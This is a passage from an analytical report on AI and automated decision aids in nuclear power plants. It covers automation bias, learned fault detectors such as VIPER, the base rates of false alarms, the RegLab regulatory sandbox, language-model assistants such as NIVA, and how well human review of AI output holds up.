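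In another experiment from Skitka's group, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to announce (omission errors) and to follow automated directions that other information contradicted (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The COSS studies used whole crews but did not compare them with individuals or give them wrong advice, so they offer little evidence on whether crews catch the automation's mistakes better than individuals do.

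A nuclear crew has more people and more formal roles than these pairs, which could help. But if the adviser's diagnosis appears on a large display, everyone in the room sees it at once, and their judgements are no longer independent. One remedy would be to withhold the diagnosis from the shift technical advisor until they have made their own assessment.

### Who should diagnose first

Like most advisers, COSS and DISKET give an answer, and the operator decides whether to accept it. Alternatively, the operator can commit to a diagnosis first, and the adviser supplies evidence for or against it.

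A more modest change is to let the adviser describe the problem without recommending an action. Manzey and colleagues summarise an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice on either the wings or the tail. One aid only identified the location of the ice, and another also recommended a response. Both helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the aid that recommended a response did more harm. But in Manzey's first experiment, students were about as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis whether or not the aid also recommended actions. Recommendations may matter less when the diagnosis largely determines what to do. In that case, withholding the recommended procedure would not protect a control-room crew from a wrong diagnosis.

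There is a good case for the usual arrangement if the aim is to reduce the total number of wrong diagnoses. In Manzey's first experiment, students with an adviser were right nearly every time the adviser was right and at most 57% of the time when it was wrong. If the adviser is right in a share *p* of cases, the students' accuracy is at most about

*p* + 0.57(1 − *p*),

which exceeds the unaided group's 91% once *p* is above 0.79. On these figures, an adviser that is right nine times in ten is better than none. The calculation assumes that people would check a less reliable adviser no more carefully, which is probably too pessimistic. It also counts all errors equally. An adviser that fails mainly in rare and serious accidents could raise average accuracy and still make the plant less safe.

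The case for having operators make their own diagnosis first rests on the fault that the adviser got wrong. Of the 14 students who worked without the adviser, 13 diagnosed that fault correctly. If the students with the adviser had written down their own diagnosis before seeing the adviser's, most would probably have faced an obvious disagreement. Some might still have deferred to the adviser, but they would almost certainly have noticed the conflict. This is an inference, because Manzey and colleagues did not test that order, and it seems that no one has tested it directly with licensed crews.

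Having the operator state a diagnosis before the adviser does also has drawbacks. It takes time, and an operator facing several failures at once may have no diagnosis to offer. Sassen and colleagues found that this was one of the situations in which an adviser was most useful. People may also defend a view once they have stated it. The shift supervisor at Three Mile Island explained away the heat in the drain pipe even though he had no adviser to support his view.

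An adviser can also help with the evidence while leaving the diagnosis to the operator. Kim, Yoon and Choi (1997), in *A Symptom-Bookkeeping Aiding for Fault Diagnosis in Dynamic Systems*, studied an aid that keeps track of symptoms. In a changing plant, one symptom can hide another or disappear when the operator compensates for it, so people have to remember what they saw earlier. The simpler turbine version of COSS similarly shows a mismatch without naming its cause.

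The two arrangements could be combined. The adviser would announce at once that something was abnormal and show which readings had departed from normal. The operator would enter a provisional diagnosis or "don't know", and the adviser would then show its own candidate diagnoses, with the readings for and against each. According to Argonne National Laboratory, PRO-AID already lists possible faults in order of probability, so this would mostly require a change to the display. With a leak like the one in the COSS study, 26 minutes before the first alarm, taking a minute for the operator's own diagnosis would do almost no harm. A fast accident may not allow that minute, but symptom-based procedures let the crew start protecting the core before anyone has made a diagnosis.

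## Learned tools for monitoring, diagnosis and forecasting

Engineers write the rules and flow equations inside a diagnostic adviser, and can read, dispute and correct them. A learned tool instead gets its behaviour from training on data. For example, it can learn how a clogged intake changes a motor's current without anyone writing a rule for it. Training adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the tool's output fits records of past clogging. The Halden programme's work on simple learned tools, for checking sensors and calibrating instruments, dates back to the 1990s (Bye, 2026, *AI and Operational Boundaries*). Fault diagnosis may now be the most active use of machine learning in the nuclear industry, according to *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review that the Swedish nuclear regulator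 commissioned.

### Three tools for one pump

Idaho National Laboratory's VIPER is a maintenance program that contains an anomaly detector, a classifier and a forecaster, the three common kinds of learned tool. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of VIPER on data recorded between 2009 and 2020 at the Salem plant in the United States. Large pumps at the plant push river water through the condenser to cool the steam leaving the turbine. Grass, debris and marine life from the river often clog the system. This fault, known as waterbox fouling, reduces the plant's electricity output. Sensors record each pump's motor current, vibration and temperatures, and how much the water warms up.

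Engineers train an anomaly detector on readings from a healthy pump. Every hour, it predicts each reading from the others and compares the prediction with the measurement. Suppose it predicts that the water will warm by 14.7°F, and the water warms by 14.8°F. An error of 0.1 is normal. A week later, grass has clogged the intake, so less water is carrying away the same heat. The water now warms by 16.5°F, while the detector predicts 14.9°F. If the largest error on healthy data was 0.9, an error of 1.6 sets off an alarm. (These numbers are invented.)

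The detector subtracts an expected value from each reading, as a model-based adviser does, but the expected value comes from past data instead of physics. The detector does not identify the fault, and it can flag the wrong sensor because each reading helps to predict the others. If the sensor measuring electric current fails, the predicted warming may also be wrong, and the alarm may appear on a normal temperature.

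VIPER's detector is an autoencoder, a program that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then approximately reconstructs the readings from them. Its error is the average squared difference between the readings and the reconstruction. Walker and colleagues trained it on healthy data alone and set the alarm threshold at the largest error in that data. It detected fouling with moderate success but missed every instance of a fault in the pump's diffuser, the part that guides water out of the pump. The threshold may have been partly responsible, since a single odd hour in the healthy data can set it too high. Walker and colleagues thought removing such outliers might allow a lower threshold.

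Engineers train a classifier on labelled examples, here of healthy pumps, fouling and one diffuser fault. The classifier then diagnoses the pump's condition by assigning new readings to one of those categories. VIPER has three classifiers that work in different ways, and it displays the diagnosis that most of them reach. The majority diagnosis was correct in three of four test cases. In the fourth, the waterbox was fouled, but only the neural network identified the fouling.

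Following the most confident classifier would have given the right answer in all four cases, mainly because the neural network was confident and correct in each. Four cases are far too few to choose between the two methods. Agreement among the classifiers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three were trained on records from the same pumps, so a gap in those records affects them all.

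VIPER forecasts each reading from its own recent values and shows the result beside the plant's operating log, so that an engineer does not mistake a planned pump stop for a fault. To be useful for planning, a forecast must also show how much time is left. If a bearing is at 150°F, the limit is 170°F and the temperature is rising by 0.5°F a day, the bearing will reach the limit in 40 days. If the rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8°F a day, it will take between 25 and 50 days, and a planner needs to see that range. The 2024 version of VIPER did not yet estimate the time to failure.

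Models that forecast failures are hard to train because actual failures are rare. Slides by Idaho National Laboratory (2024) include a check that doesn't need many failures, which is whether anomaly scores rise as a problem develops and fall after maintenance fixes it.

### How learned tools fail differently

A rule-based adviser that meets an unfamiliar fault often finds no matching rule and has little to report. A classifier still has to choose from the categories in its training data. Many neural networks calculate a score *z* for each category and convert the scores into confidence levels with the formula

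confidence in category *k* = e^*z*ₖ / (e^*z*₁ + e^*z*₂ + e^*z*₃).

The network's confidence percentages always add up to 100% across the categories it knows. Suppose a bearing is failing, a fault the network was not trained on, and the scores are 1 for "healthy", 6 for "fouling" and 2 for "diffuser fault". The network reports fouling with 98% confidence. If the bearing gets worse and the more extreme readings double all three scores, the confidence in fouling rises to 99.96%. The percentage measures only how a known category scores relative to the others, so it can be high even when none of them fits.

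One remedy is to check separately whether the new readings resemble the training data. VIPER has such a check, but it classed all four test cases as outside the training data, including the healthy pump and those the classifiers got right, so it could not help an engineer decide which diagnoses to doubt. Walker and colleagues suspected that the number of variables, or the shortage of fault data, had made the check too strict.

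The training data may also differ from the plant. Because real faults are scarce, developers often train tools on simulated data. Håkansson and Blackett cite a survey in which 67% of the applications did so. A simulator can produce as many faults as a developer needs, but its sensors may be cleaner and its equipment newer than the real ones. A high score on simulated faults is therefore weak evidence of how a tool will perform in a control room. Rule-based advisers are also tested on simulators and so have the same problem, but an engineer can at least inspect each rule and consider whether it holds in the real plant.

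Even a tool trained on the right plant can become outdated, which engineers call drift. The relationships between readings change when a new motor draws a different current or a technician recalibrates a sensor. Seasons can also change them. *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption* (Agarwal, Walker and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report on the Salem pumps, noted that one of the bearing temperatures was higher in summer than in winter. A detector trained only on winter data could raise alarms all summer. Regular retraining solves that problem, but a fault that develops slowly enough can then enter the training data as normal behaviour.

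The last difference is in how much an operator can conclude from the absence of an alarm. An engineer can list the conditions that written alarm rules cover, and so knows roughly what they will miss. Nobody could have told from inspecting VIPER's autoencoder that it would miss the diffuser fault. Walker and colleagues found this out by testing it on data from such a fault. There is no such test for a fault that has never happened at the plant, so when no alarm appears, an operator can't tell whether the pump is healthy or the detector has missed the fault.

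### One real alarm in 106

A detector can have an impressive record in testing and still produce almost nothing but false alarms, because faults are so rare. Suppose a detector examines a pump once an hour and there is a fault in one of every 10,000 hours, or about once in 14 months. The detector catches 95% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy hours. Over 10,000 hours, it produces an average of 0.95 real alarms and 99.99 false ones, so only about one alarm in 106 is real. In general,

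share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of hours with a fault, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate.

If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, a false alarm every four days means the crew spends about 53 hours investigating alarms for every real fault it finds. A plant with 50 such detectors would have a false alarm every two hours. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time, and experience would reinforce the habit. The crew at Three Mile Island discounted the hot drain pipe for a similar reason.

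The obvious solution is to reduce false alarms. The table shows the effect if the detector still catches 95% of faults.

| False alarms per healthy hour | False alarms in 10,000 hours | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 in 106 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | about half |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

Operators should take every alarm from the best of these detectors seriously. They would also have good reason to rely on the detector when it gives no alarm. The chance of a fault in any given hour is 1 in 10,000 before they look at the detector, and about 1 in 200,000 if they see no alarm. They could then sensibly check the pump by hand less often, as with any more reliable aid.

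The detector still misses one fault in 20, and the operators have no way of noticing. On a single pump, a miss would happen about once in 23 years, so most operators would never experience one. Across 100 such pumps, it would happen about every 12 weeks. If the detector can't see a certain kind of fault at all, as with VIPER's autoencoder and the diffuser, its silence doesn't make that fault any less likely. Volunteers in the monitoring experiments of the 1990s overlooked failures that came several times an hour, and operators have much more reason to stop looking when a detector is silent for a year.

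In practice, lowering the false-alarm rate usually lowers the detection rate too. Engineers mostly do it by raising the alarm threshold, so a fault has to be larger to trigger an alarm. They can also require several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in a million hours, and the detector would still catch 86% of faults that lasted three hours. But false alarms tend to come in runs. A recalibrated sensor that causes one this hour will probably cause another the next, so the real improvement is smaller.

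The calculation explains why people might come to ignore a detector or rely on it too much, but it isn't evidence that they do. Testing whether they do would require crews to work for months with detectors of different quality.

### What RegLab #1 concluded

The most relevant official exercise on such detectors is RegLab (International Regulatory Laboratory). It is a "sandbox" in which regulators and companies discuss a new technology before anyone applies to use it. Finance, aviation and medicine have used similar arrangements. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Regulatory Sandbox* (2025), RegLab followed a British pilot in 2023 and an international one in 2024, and runs until September 2027.

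The first cycle, RegLab #1, examined a hypothetical program that would use AI to monitor real-time data from many sensors and flag behaviour that differs from what operators expect. About 30 people from regulators, plant operators, vendors and technology firms discussed it in Toronto in October 2025. Their organisations came from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *AI in nuclear operations* lists four aims for the program: detecting faults early, managing the plant's changing level of risk, scheduling maintenance by risk, and justifying operation closer to the plant's limits.

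A mistake by the program would matter more for some of these aims than for others. If the program only gives early warning, a missed fault leaves the crew no worse off than without it, provided the crew has kept up its other checks. If the program schedules maintenance, the plant may postpone an inspection that might have found the fault, because the program reported none. If the program is used to justify running the plant closer to its limits, it reduces the margin that helps protect against its own errors, since plants keep that margin partly because instruments can be wrong and people can miss things.

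Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes two workshops in which the participants worked through a mock case for the program's safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection. They saw potential for larger safety margins, earlier detection and lower costs. For uses with serious safety consequences, however, they concluded that the plant would need both explainable output from the program and defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to an accident.

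This conclusion seems right, and the false-alarm calculation suggests a reason for it. An explanation comes with an alarm and helps an operator decide whether the alarm is real. When the detector misses a fault, it raises no alarm, so there is nothing to explain. Only something outside the detector can then catch the fault, such as an ordinary alarm, a person on a round or the reactor protection system.

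The participants suggested several such layers. A set of fixed rules or a physics model could check the program's output, or the program could serve as a second analysis beside the conventional one. They also proposed tight boundaries to keep the program from operating in conditions it was not trained for. VIPER's attempt at such a boundary shows that building one is difficult.

A physics check can catch some of a learned tool's errors because the two fail for different reasons. A mass balance, for example, would expose a leak that the tool had missed, unless both relied on the same frozen flow meter. The independent verification of data that the participants called for therefore matters for these checks as well as for training. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* emphasises that the data must be well governed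 and representative, not just plentiful.

The participants worried that workers might fear for their jobs and that operators might lose skills. They also thought that giving regulators access to real-time plant data could shift legal responsibility. They recommended that working groups write guidance on testing AI, on the practical limits of its use, and on training for developers and plant staff.

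RegLab #1 carries the authority of organisations from seven countries, but it was a structured discussion of a hypothetical program, so nobody measured how often such a detector fails or how crews respond to it. It is good evidence of what regulators and plants are likely to ask for, and Nuclear News reports that the participants considered technical justification an unsolved problem.

### Inside and outside the control loop

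Idaho National Laboratory's product page for VIPER describes the software as a tool for system engineers and monitoring analysts, who do not operate the plant. An engineer who sees a diagnosis of fouling can look at the trends, ask a colleague and arrange an inspection for the following week. If the same diagnosis appeared in the control room, an operator might stop a pump or reduce power within minutes.

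Bye argues that how strictly a plant treats a learned tool should depend on whether people use it inside the control loop, to control the plant in real time. Outside the loop, they have more time to consider what an answer implies, so human oversight should be easier. Regulation is also lighter there, which is why plants have adopted learned tools for maintenance first.

For tools inside the loop, Bye emphasizes confinement, which means limiting what a tool receives and what it can affect. In one example from the chemical industry, a learned controller kept a tank's level steady where a conventional controller could not. Engineers can test such a controller thoroughly for its one job, and a separate safety system can deal with the consequences if it fails. The plant's safety case then rests on the conventional safety system, not the learned controller. A tool that advises operators on the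 state of the whole plant is much harder to confine, because its advice can influence almost anything they do.

Bye also points out that engineers can, to some extent, expect a trained program to give the same output for the same input, so they can test it much like other software. This is an advantage over language models, but a classifier that mistakes a failing bearing for fouling will repeat the mistake every time it gets the same data.

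The boundary between offline tools and tools in the control loop is not firm. Maintenance can leave a hidden fault that matters only when the equipment has to work, as may have happened with the closed feedwater valves at Three Mile Island. If a learned tool wrongly reports that an emergency pump is healthy and an engineer postpones its inspection, the error affects the control loop months later. An offline tool can also become part of the loop without a software change, for instance when remote experts start using it to advise operators during a disturbance. A plant therefore has to review how people use a tool as well as what the tool was approved for.

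### Plant staff and students with learned advice

The first test of the Salem interface involved two analysts who monitor equipment for the plant's owner. Each considered six scenarios, in which the program reported either a healthy pump or fouling, with low, medium or high confidence. They then decided whether to recommend maintenance or wait for more information. Between them they saw six diagnoses of fouling and recommended maintenance for only one, which had high confidence.

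The explanations on the screen contributed to the analysts' distrust. The program listed the readings that influenced each diagnosis, and when motor and bearing temperatures ranked highly, the analysts became more sceptical because they did not think those readings helped to identify fouling. They may well have been right, because one of the temperatures varies with the seasons. They also wanted to see trends, and said they would trust the program more if its conclusions usually matched their own.

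Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that a choice between acting and waiting was a poor measure of trust, and two people are too few to represent a profession. Their result still points to a practical problem. The program saves analysts no time if they verify every diagnosis by hand, but they will miss its mistakes if they stop verifying.

In 2024, Walker and colleagues showed a later version to staff at an event held by the plant's owner, and between 14 and 24 people answered each question. Of the 22 asked whether any information was unnecessary, 17 said none was. Several wanted more information, such as normal ranges and the time to failure. Some suggested that users should reach their own conclusion before seeing the program's, so that trust could grow if the two kept agreeing. This is close to the arrangement in which an operator commits to a diagnosis before seeing the adviser's. The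 staff saw a demonstration of two to five minutes and made no decisions with the program, so their answers reflect their preferences and can't establish how they would use it.

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment, in which 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. After an hour of training, they spent an hour on three scenarios of increasing difficulty, from a failed pressure controller to a failed temperature controller that threatened to overheat the reactor.

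The first of four groups had paper procedures and an unprioritised list of alarms. The second had the same procedures with prioritised alarms, the third had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had an AI adviser that suggested what to do. The adviser's design drew on influence diagrams, a way of modelling decisions with probabilities, so it may have been only partly a learned tool.

Many people in the fourth group ignored the adviser and used the on-screen procedures. Some used the adviser only when they had no time to work through a procedure. Several did not notice its suggestions at first, and others skipped crucial steps while following the adviser's suggestions. People who tried to follow both the adviser and the procedure at once sometimes thought the two conflicted, performed worse as a result, and stopped using the adviser.

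Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators use their own judgement first and then choose whether to see the adviser's suggestion. This is plausible, but they base it on observing participants, report no effect sizes for those observations, and did not compare this approach with showing the suggestion immediately. The clearest lesson is that an adviser should fit the procedures operators already follow, for example by pointing to a step in the procedure instead of giving a second set of instructions.

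Both the analysts and the students relied too little on the software more often than they relied on it too much. This doesn't rule out complacency, which develops after an aid has worked well for some time. The software was new to all of them, and none of these studies lasted long enough to observe complacency. The studies also didn't test licensed nuclear crews with a learned tool, so the best evidence on how such crews would respond still comes from experiments with older kinds of automation.

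### Explanations, confidence and staged displays

VIPER explains a diagnosis with a method called LIME, which makes small changes to the readings, records how the classifier's output changes, and ranks the readings by their influence. Two of the classifiers correctly diagnosed the diffuser fault, but for different reasons. The neural network gave most weight to how much the water had warmed, while the random forest relied most on a bearing temperature between about 91 and 108°F, because the few examples of the fault in its training data fell in that range.

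That range could reflect the fault or just the time of year it occurred. LIME cannot show which, because it describes the classifier and not the pump. An explanation like this is most useful to someone who knows the equipment well enough to recognise a bad reason, as the two analysts did. It may do harm if it makes a wrong diagnosis look well supported. Bye thinks explanations should concern the user's task more than the program's inner workings.

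Confidence levels are hardest to verify for the rare faults that operators most need help with. The first Salem interface showed confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" and revealed the percentage only when the user pointed at the word, because people often misjudge probabilities. Either form helps only if it is accurate, meaning that about nine in ten diagnoses with 90% confidence turn out to be right. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 85 diagnosed faults to distinguish a classifier that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. Salem could supply that many cases of fouling, but some of its other faults occurred only once in the whole period.

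Shin and Lee, in *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, propose a second classifier that estimates whether the first classifier's diagnosis can be trusted. It checks the readings that influenced the diagnosis for patterns typical of wrong answers. This could catch a diagnosis that relies on an odd set of readings. But the second classifier also learns from past examples, so it may be just as unreliable for a new type of fault.

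A more promising approach is to present the diagnosis in stages and give operators the means to check it. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a control-room display designed this way. It shows the most likely diagnosis and the matching procedure, and the operator can open a list of alternatives with their confidence levels. Other panels show how long the crew has before the reactor trips and which plant systems contributed most to the diagnosis. A verification panel shows whether the plant meets each of the procedure's entry conditions and warns of faulty sensors. The operator can select any item to see the current readings and their trends.

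The entry conditions are probably the most valuable part. People wrote them, and they do not depend on the classifier, so they provide the kind of rule-based cross-check that the RegLab participants wanted. If the classifier indicates a steam generator leak but the radiation condition is not met, the operator has a specific reason to doubt the diagnosis. This check would be weaker if the classifier and the conditions relied on the same faulty sensor. The sensor warning appears only when the software has found a fault, so here too an operator has to judge whether the absence of a warning means that the sensors are working or that the software has missed a fault.

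The order of the stages is more questionable. The operator sees the leading diagnosis first and has to ask for the alternatives, which makes it easy to accept the first answer. Some of Manzey's students ended up with a wrong diagnosis even after opening every relevant reading. Showing two or three candidates at the start, each with the evidence against it, might encourage a real comparison, but it would also make the screen busier.

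Cho and Lee have not yet tested the display with operators, but plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure diagnostic accuracy, response time and situation awareness. The test would be most informative if some scenarios contained a fault missing from the classifier's training data. The classifier would then probably give a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, and the experimenters could see whether the entry conditions and trends lead crews to reject it.

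## Language-model assistants and agents

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes replies to questions and instructions. An agent is software that uses such a model to carry out a series of steps, such as searching a database or clicking through a screen. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false text, which engineers call hallucination. This text reads as smoothly as true text, so an operator cannot detect the error from the wording alone.

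### What plants use in late 2026

IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of an October 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, reports that nearly all 94 American reactors had the chance to use AI in their work that year and that most did. The tools search documents, sort reports and draft text, but do not operate the plant. Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of the developer Atomic Canyon, told the magazine that nobody wants a machine making decisions that could affect operations.

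Atomic Canyon's main product is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which it released to the whole American fleet in August. It developed NIVA with INPO, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). One part of NIVA answers questions using regulations, standards and technical reports. Another searches records of past problems at plants. Before Three Mile Island, nobody passed the warning from Davis-Besse on to other plants. A search like this might have found it, if someone had recorded it and someone else had looked for it.

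In Austin (2026), *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, the proposed design includes retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first searches for relevant passages and the language model then writes an answer from them. The search relies on a second kind of model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of how close two lists **a** and **b** are is

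similarity = **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. An engineer who asks about a relief valve that "failed to reseat" can then find a report about one that "stuck open", although the two phrases have no words in common. The software passes only the closest matches to the language model, perhaps ten passages.

NIVA's answers include citations, so a reader can open the record behind each statement. This works well for catching invented facts but poorly for catching omissions. If the most important report ranked eleventh in the search, the answer could be incomplete even though all ten of its citations were correct.

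Nuclear Engineering International reports that earlier field testing at the Diablo Canyon plant proved the developer's AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but it gives no error rate. NIVA had a six-month pilot. Neither that article nor Austin's slides, which label every screenshot as unverified output, report how often participating staff opened the citations. The American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* reports that the industry had no standard test for such tools in September 2025, when Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory planned to create one.

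A third part of NIVA, a diagnostic adviser for troubleshooting, was due to start a pilot in late 2026. It will suggest which equipment may have failed and guide staff through the problem step by step. Engineers are supposed to check its suggestions against plant records before they act. But records only describe how equipment behaved in the past and can't confirm what is wrong with it now, so someone still has to inspect it.

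### Why sorting paperwork matters for safety

American plants must promptly identify and correct faults that could affect quality, so workers file a condition report whenever they notice a problem. The reports range from a cracked sidewalk to a potentially unsafe condition in the plant, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *CAP Intelligent Advisor*. Someone then has to judge how serious each problem is and who should deal with it. Nuclearn sells software that does much of this sorting. Its *Backlogs are risk* assumes a plant with 40 reports a day that each take 15 minutes to screen. If the software screened half, the plant would save five hours a day, or about 1,800 hours a year.

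A sorting mistake, like a wrong result from a maintenance tool, can affect the control room months later. If the software classifies a report of a slow-closing emergency valve as minor, staff put off the repair, and the valve may stick open during an accident. Speakers at a 2021 NRC workshop described the programme that handles these reports as a cornerstone of the NRC's oversight of reactors, so a misclassified report could also mislead inspectors.

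Manual sorting of condition reports is also subjective and prone to error, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, and software could well do better. The best available figure comes from SJF Ventures, one of Nuclearn's investors. Its *Why We Invested in Nuclearn* reports that Nuclearn's tools automated 87% of more than 38,000 condition reports in one case, with 99.95% accuracy in decisions that matter to the regulator.

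If that accuracy applies to all of the roughly 33,000 automated reports, about 17 were wrong. Those errors would matter little if the reports concerned trivial problems, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether they did. If exactly 17 of the 33,000 reports described serious faults, a program that labelled every report as minor would also be 99.95% accurate while missing all of them. A plant therefore needs to know what share of the serious reports the software catches.

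Having people re-sort a random 5% of the automated reports would help estimate the error rate, but 95% of the misfiled serious reports would still get through. It would probably be safer to send every report about emergency equipment to a person, however the software had sorted it. This would use up some of the time saved and would work only if the software or the technician had identified the equipment correctly.

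### The criticism and the developers' reply

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, who are among the most prominent critics of these uses, argue in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that the push to build power plants for AI is undermining nuclear regulation, and that using generative AI for licensing oversimplifies the work. Both support nuclear energy. In AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI To Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra attributes nuclear energy's safety to the time people spend on licensing and on learning from what has gone wrong. On this view, writing a safety analysis is valuable partly because it makes engineers think through how the plant could fail. If software writes the analysis, the document may look the same even though nobody has done that thinking.

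In a US Department of Energy experiment, a team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a job that normally takes four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. Khlaaf told 404 Media that AI-written safety analysis, combined with an aim of less than 5% human intervention in normal operation, amounted to "a concerted effort to move away from humans in the loop". The 5% figure is weaker evidence for this than the licensing work, because operators already intervene rarely when a reactor runs steadily, and a crew can supervise well without touching the controls.

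Developers and officials reply that people review the output. Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology official, told a symposium that the agency's experts are always validating it. Jackson Harter, an Idaho National Laboratory scientist who uses AI to draft regulatory and safety documents, said in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that AI gets an expert 70% to 90% of the way. He said the expert must examine the result and is responsible for it.

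Harter's answer is reasonable, but the remaining 10% to 30% is not marked, so the expert has to read everything to find it. At ten minutes a page, one person would need about 35 hours to check 208 pages. The application would then take about a week rather than a day, which is still much faster than the weeks needed to write it by hand. A plant that schedules only one day for the work will put pressure on the reviewer to skim.

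The reply also applies better to drafting than to sorting. If software screens 87% of condition reports automatically, people presumably review few of them individually. The consultancy ScottMadden even asks whether every condition report still needs to reach the plant's screening committee.

Some developers want software to do the checking as well. One proposal, in slides on the NRC website, would divide a regulatory screening among several AI agents and copy the checks that people use, including peer checks and independent verification. Giving each agent a narrow task may well reduce errors, but agents that use the same language model and read the same documents are not independent checkers.

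### Automation bias in slow work

Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, has made the most detailed case that human review could fail. His *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026) is about experts who use AI to help review risk assessments and safety evidence. It argues that the important question is whether anyone will notice when the AI makes a mistake.

The evidence cited here comes mostly from medicine and aviation. In a randomised study of clinicians in 13 American states, an accurate AI model improved diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one reduced it by 11.3 points. When the biased model's predictions came with explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the improvement was not statistically significant. In several other medical studies, clinicians changed a right answer to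 a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after consulting a computer. In flight simulators, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert after saying they would not.

The clinicians' results also suggest that AI is usually worth having. Suppose a share *q* of its outputs is as bad as the biased model's and the rest are as good as the accurate model's. The average change in accuracy, in percentage points, is then

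4.4(1 − *q*) − 11.3*q*,

which is positive as long as *q* is below 28%. With the lower estimate of the benefit, 2.9 points, the limit is about 20%. Few plants would buy a tool that was wrong so often. As with diagnostic advisers, the greater danger is a mistake in a rare and important case.

Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear review, because the tools are new there. He also recognises that slow work has advantages, since a licence review can take months and involves several people who have to justify their conclusions in writing. He infers that such a review is still vulnerable, for four reasons. Reviewers may get used to a reliable tool over months or years and begin to treat the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong. They may accept its summary of a submission too long to read in full. They may lose the skill to review without it. Each may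 also assume that a colleague has checked the output.

The last of these has the best experimental support, because two-person crews in Skitka's experiments missed as many unannounced events as individuals did. However, those crews worked in a simulator, not on a months-long review with named sign-offs. The argument about skill is essentially Bainbridge's, applied to reading instead of control. The first is plausible but the least tested, since the clinicians' study measured how people respond to bad advice, not how their vigilance changes over two years.

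For the most important findings, Stein wants a qualified reviewer to reach an initial view before seeing the AI's. He would link every finding to its source, show its assumptions prominently, and make a named person responsible for each judgement. He would also hold regular exercises in which staff work without AI. He suggests planting errors in the AI's output and recording how many the reviewers find.

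Planted errors are probably the best of these ideas because they measure oversight directly, but they require many documents to plant them in. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 70%, an organisation needs about 60 planted errors before the change and 60 after it. A plant that handles 14,600 condition reports a year can easily include that many. A regulator with a handful of licence applications would have to plant many errors in each one, and reviewers would soon expect them.

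### AutoGraph clicks through the screens

Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker Nvidia are working towards a demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI, according to POWER. Nuclearn's chief executive, Bradley Fox, said in TechCrunch's *Nuclearn gets $10.5M to help the nuclear industry embrace AI* that nobody was proposing to let AI run a reactor, but that is no longer quite true. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have built agents to help operators in the control room.

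The first step was a program that navigates the screens. *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that one line of a procedure can require several clicks in a digital control room. In one example, an operator checking whether a pressure is 13.86 megapascals has to open a flowchart, choose the right part of the plant, select a display and then find the value.

The researchers recorded people's clicks and used them to build AutoGraph's map of the interface by hand. Each point on the map gives the name and position of an item on a screen, and each link connects a menu to something it opens. Given a procedure step, AutoGraph finds the matching item, works out the path to it and makes the clicks. It also marks steps that need several clicks as likely sources of human error. As described, AutoGraph does not use a language model.

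Six graduate students performed the tasks on a full-scope simulator of the HTR-PM, a Chinese plant with two gas-cooled reactors. Each of the 29 steps required them to check a value, and the fastest student won a reward. AutoGraph was significantly faster than the students, which is unsurprising because it already had the location of everything stored. The experiment did not test oversight, because nobody supervised AutoGraph or had to check it for mistakes.

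Xiao and colleagues suggest that operators will trust the program more because they can watch it click, but they did not measure trust. More trust would not necessarily be good. At Halden, the displays for an automated start-up agent increased operators' trust while their detection got worse. A wrong click does little harm when the task is to read a number, but the same mechanism could press the button for a pump. If a software update moved the buttons and nobody updated the map, the program could press the wrong one.

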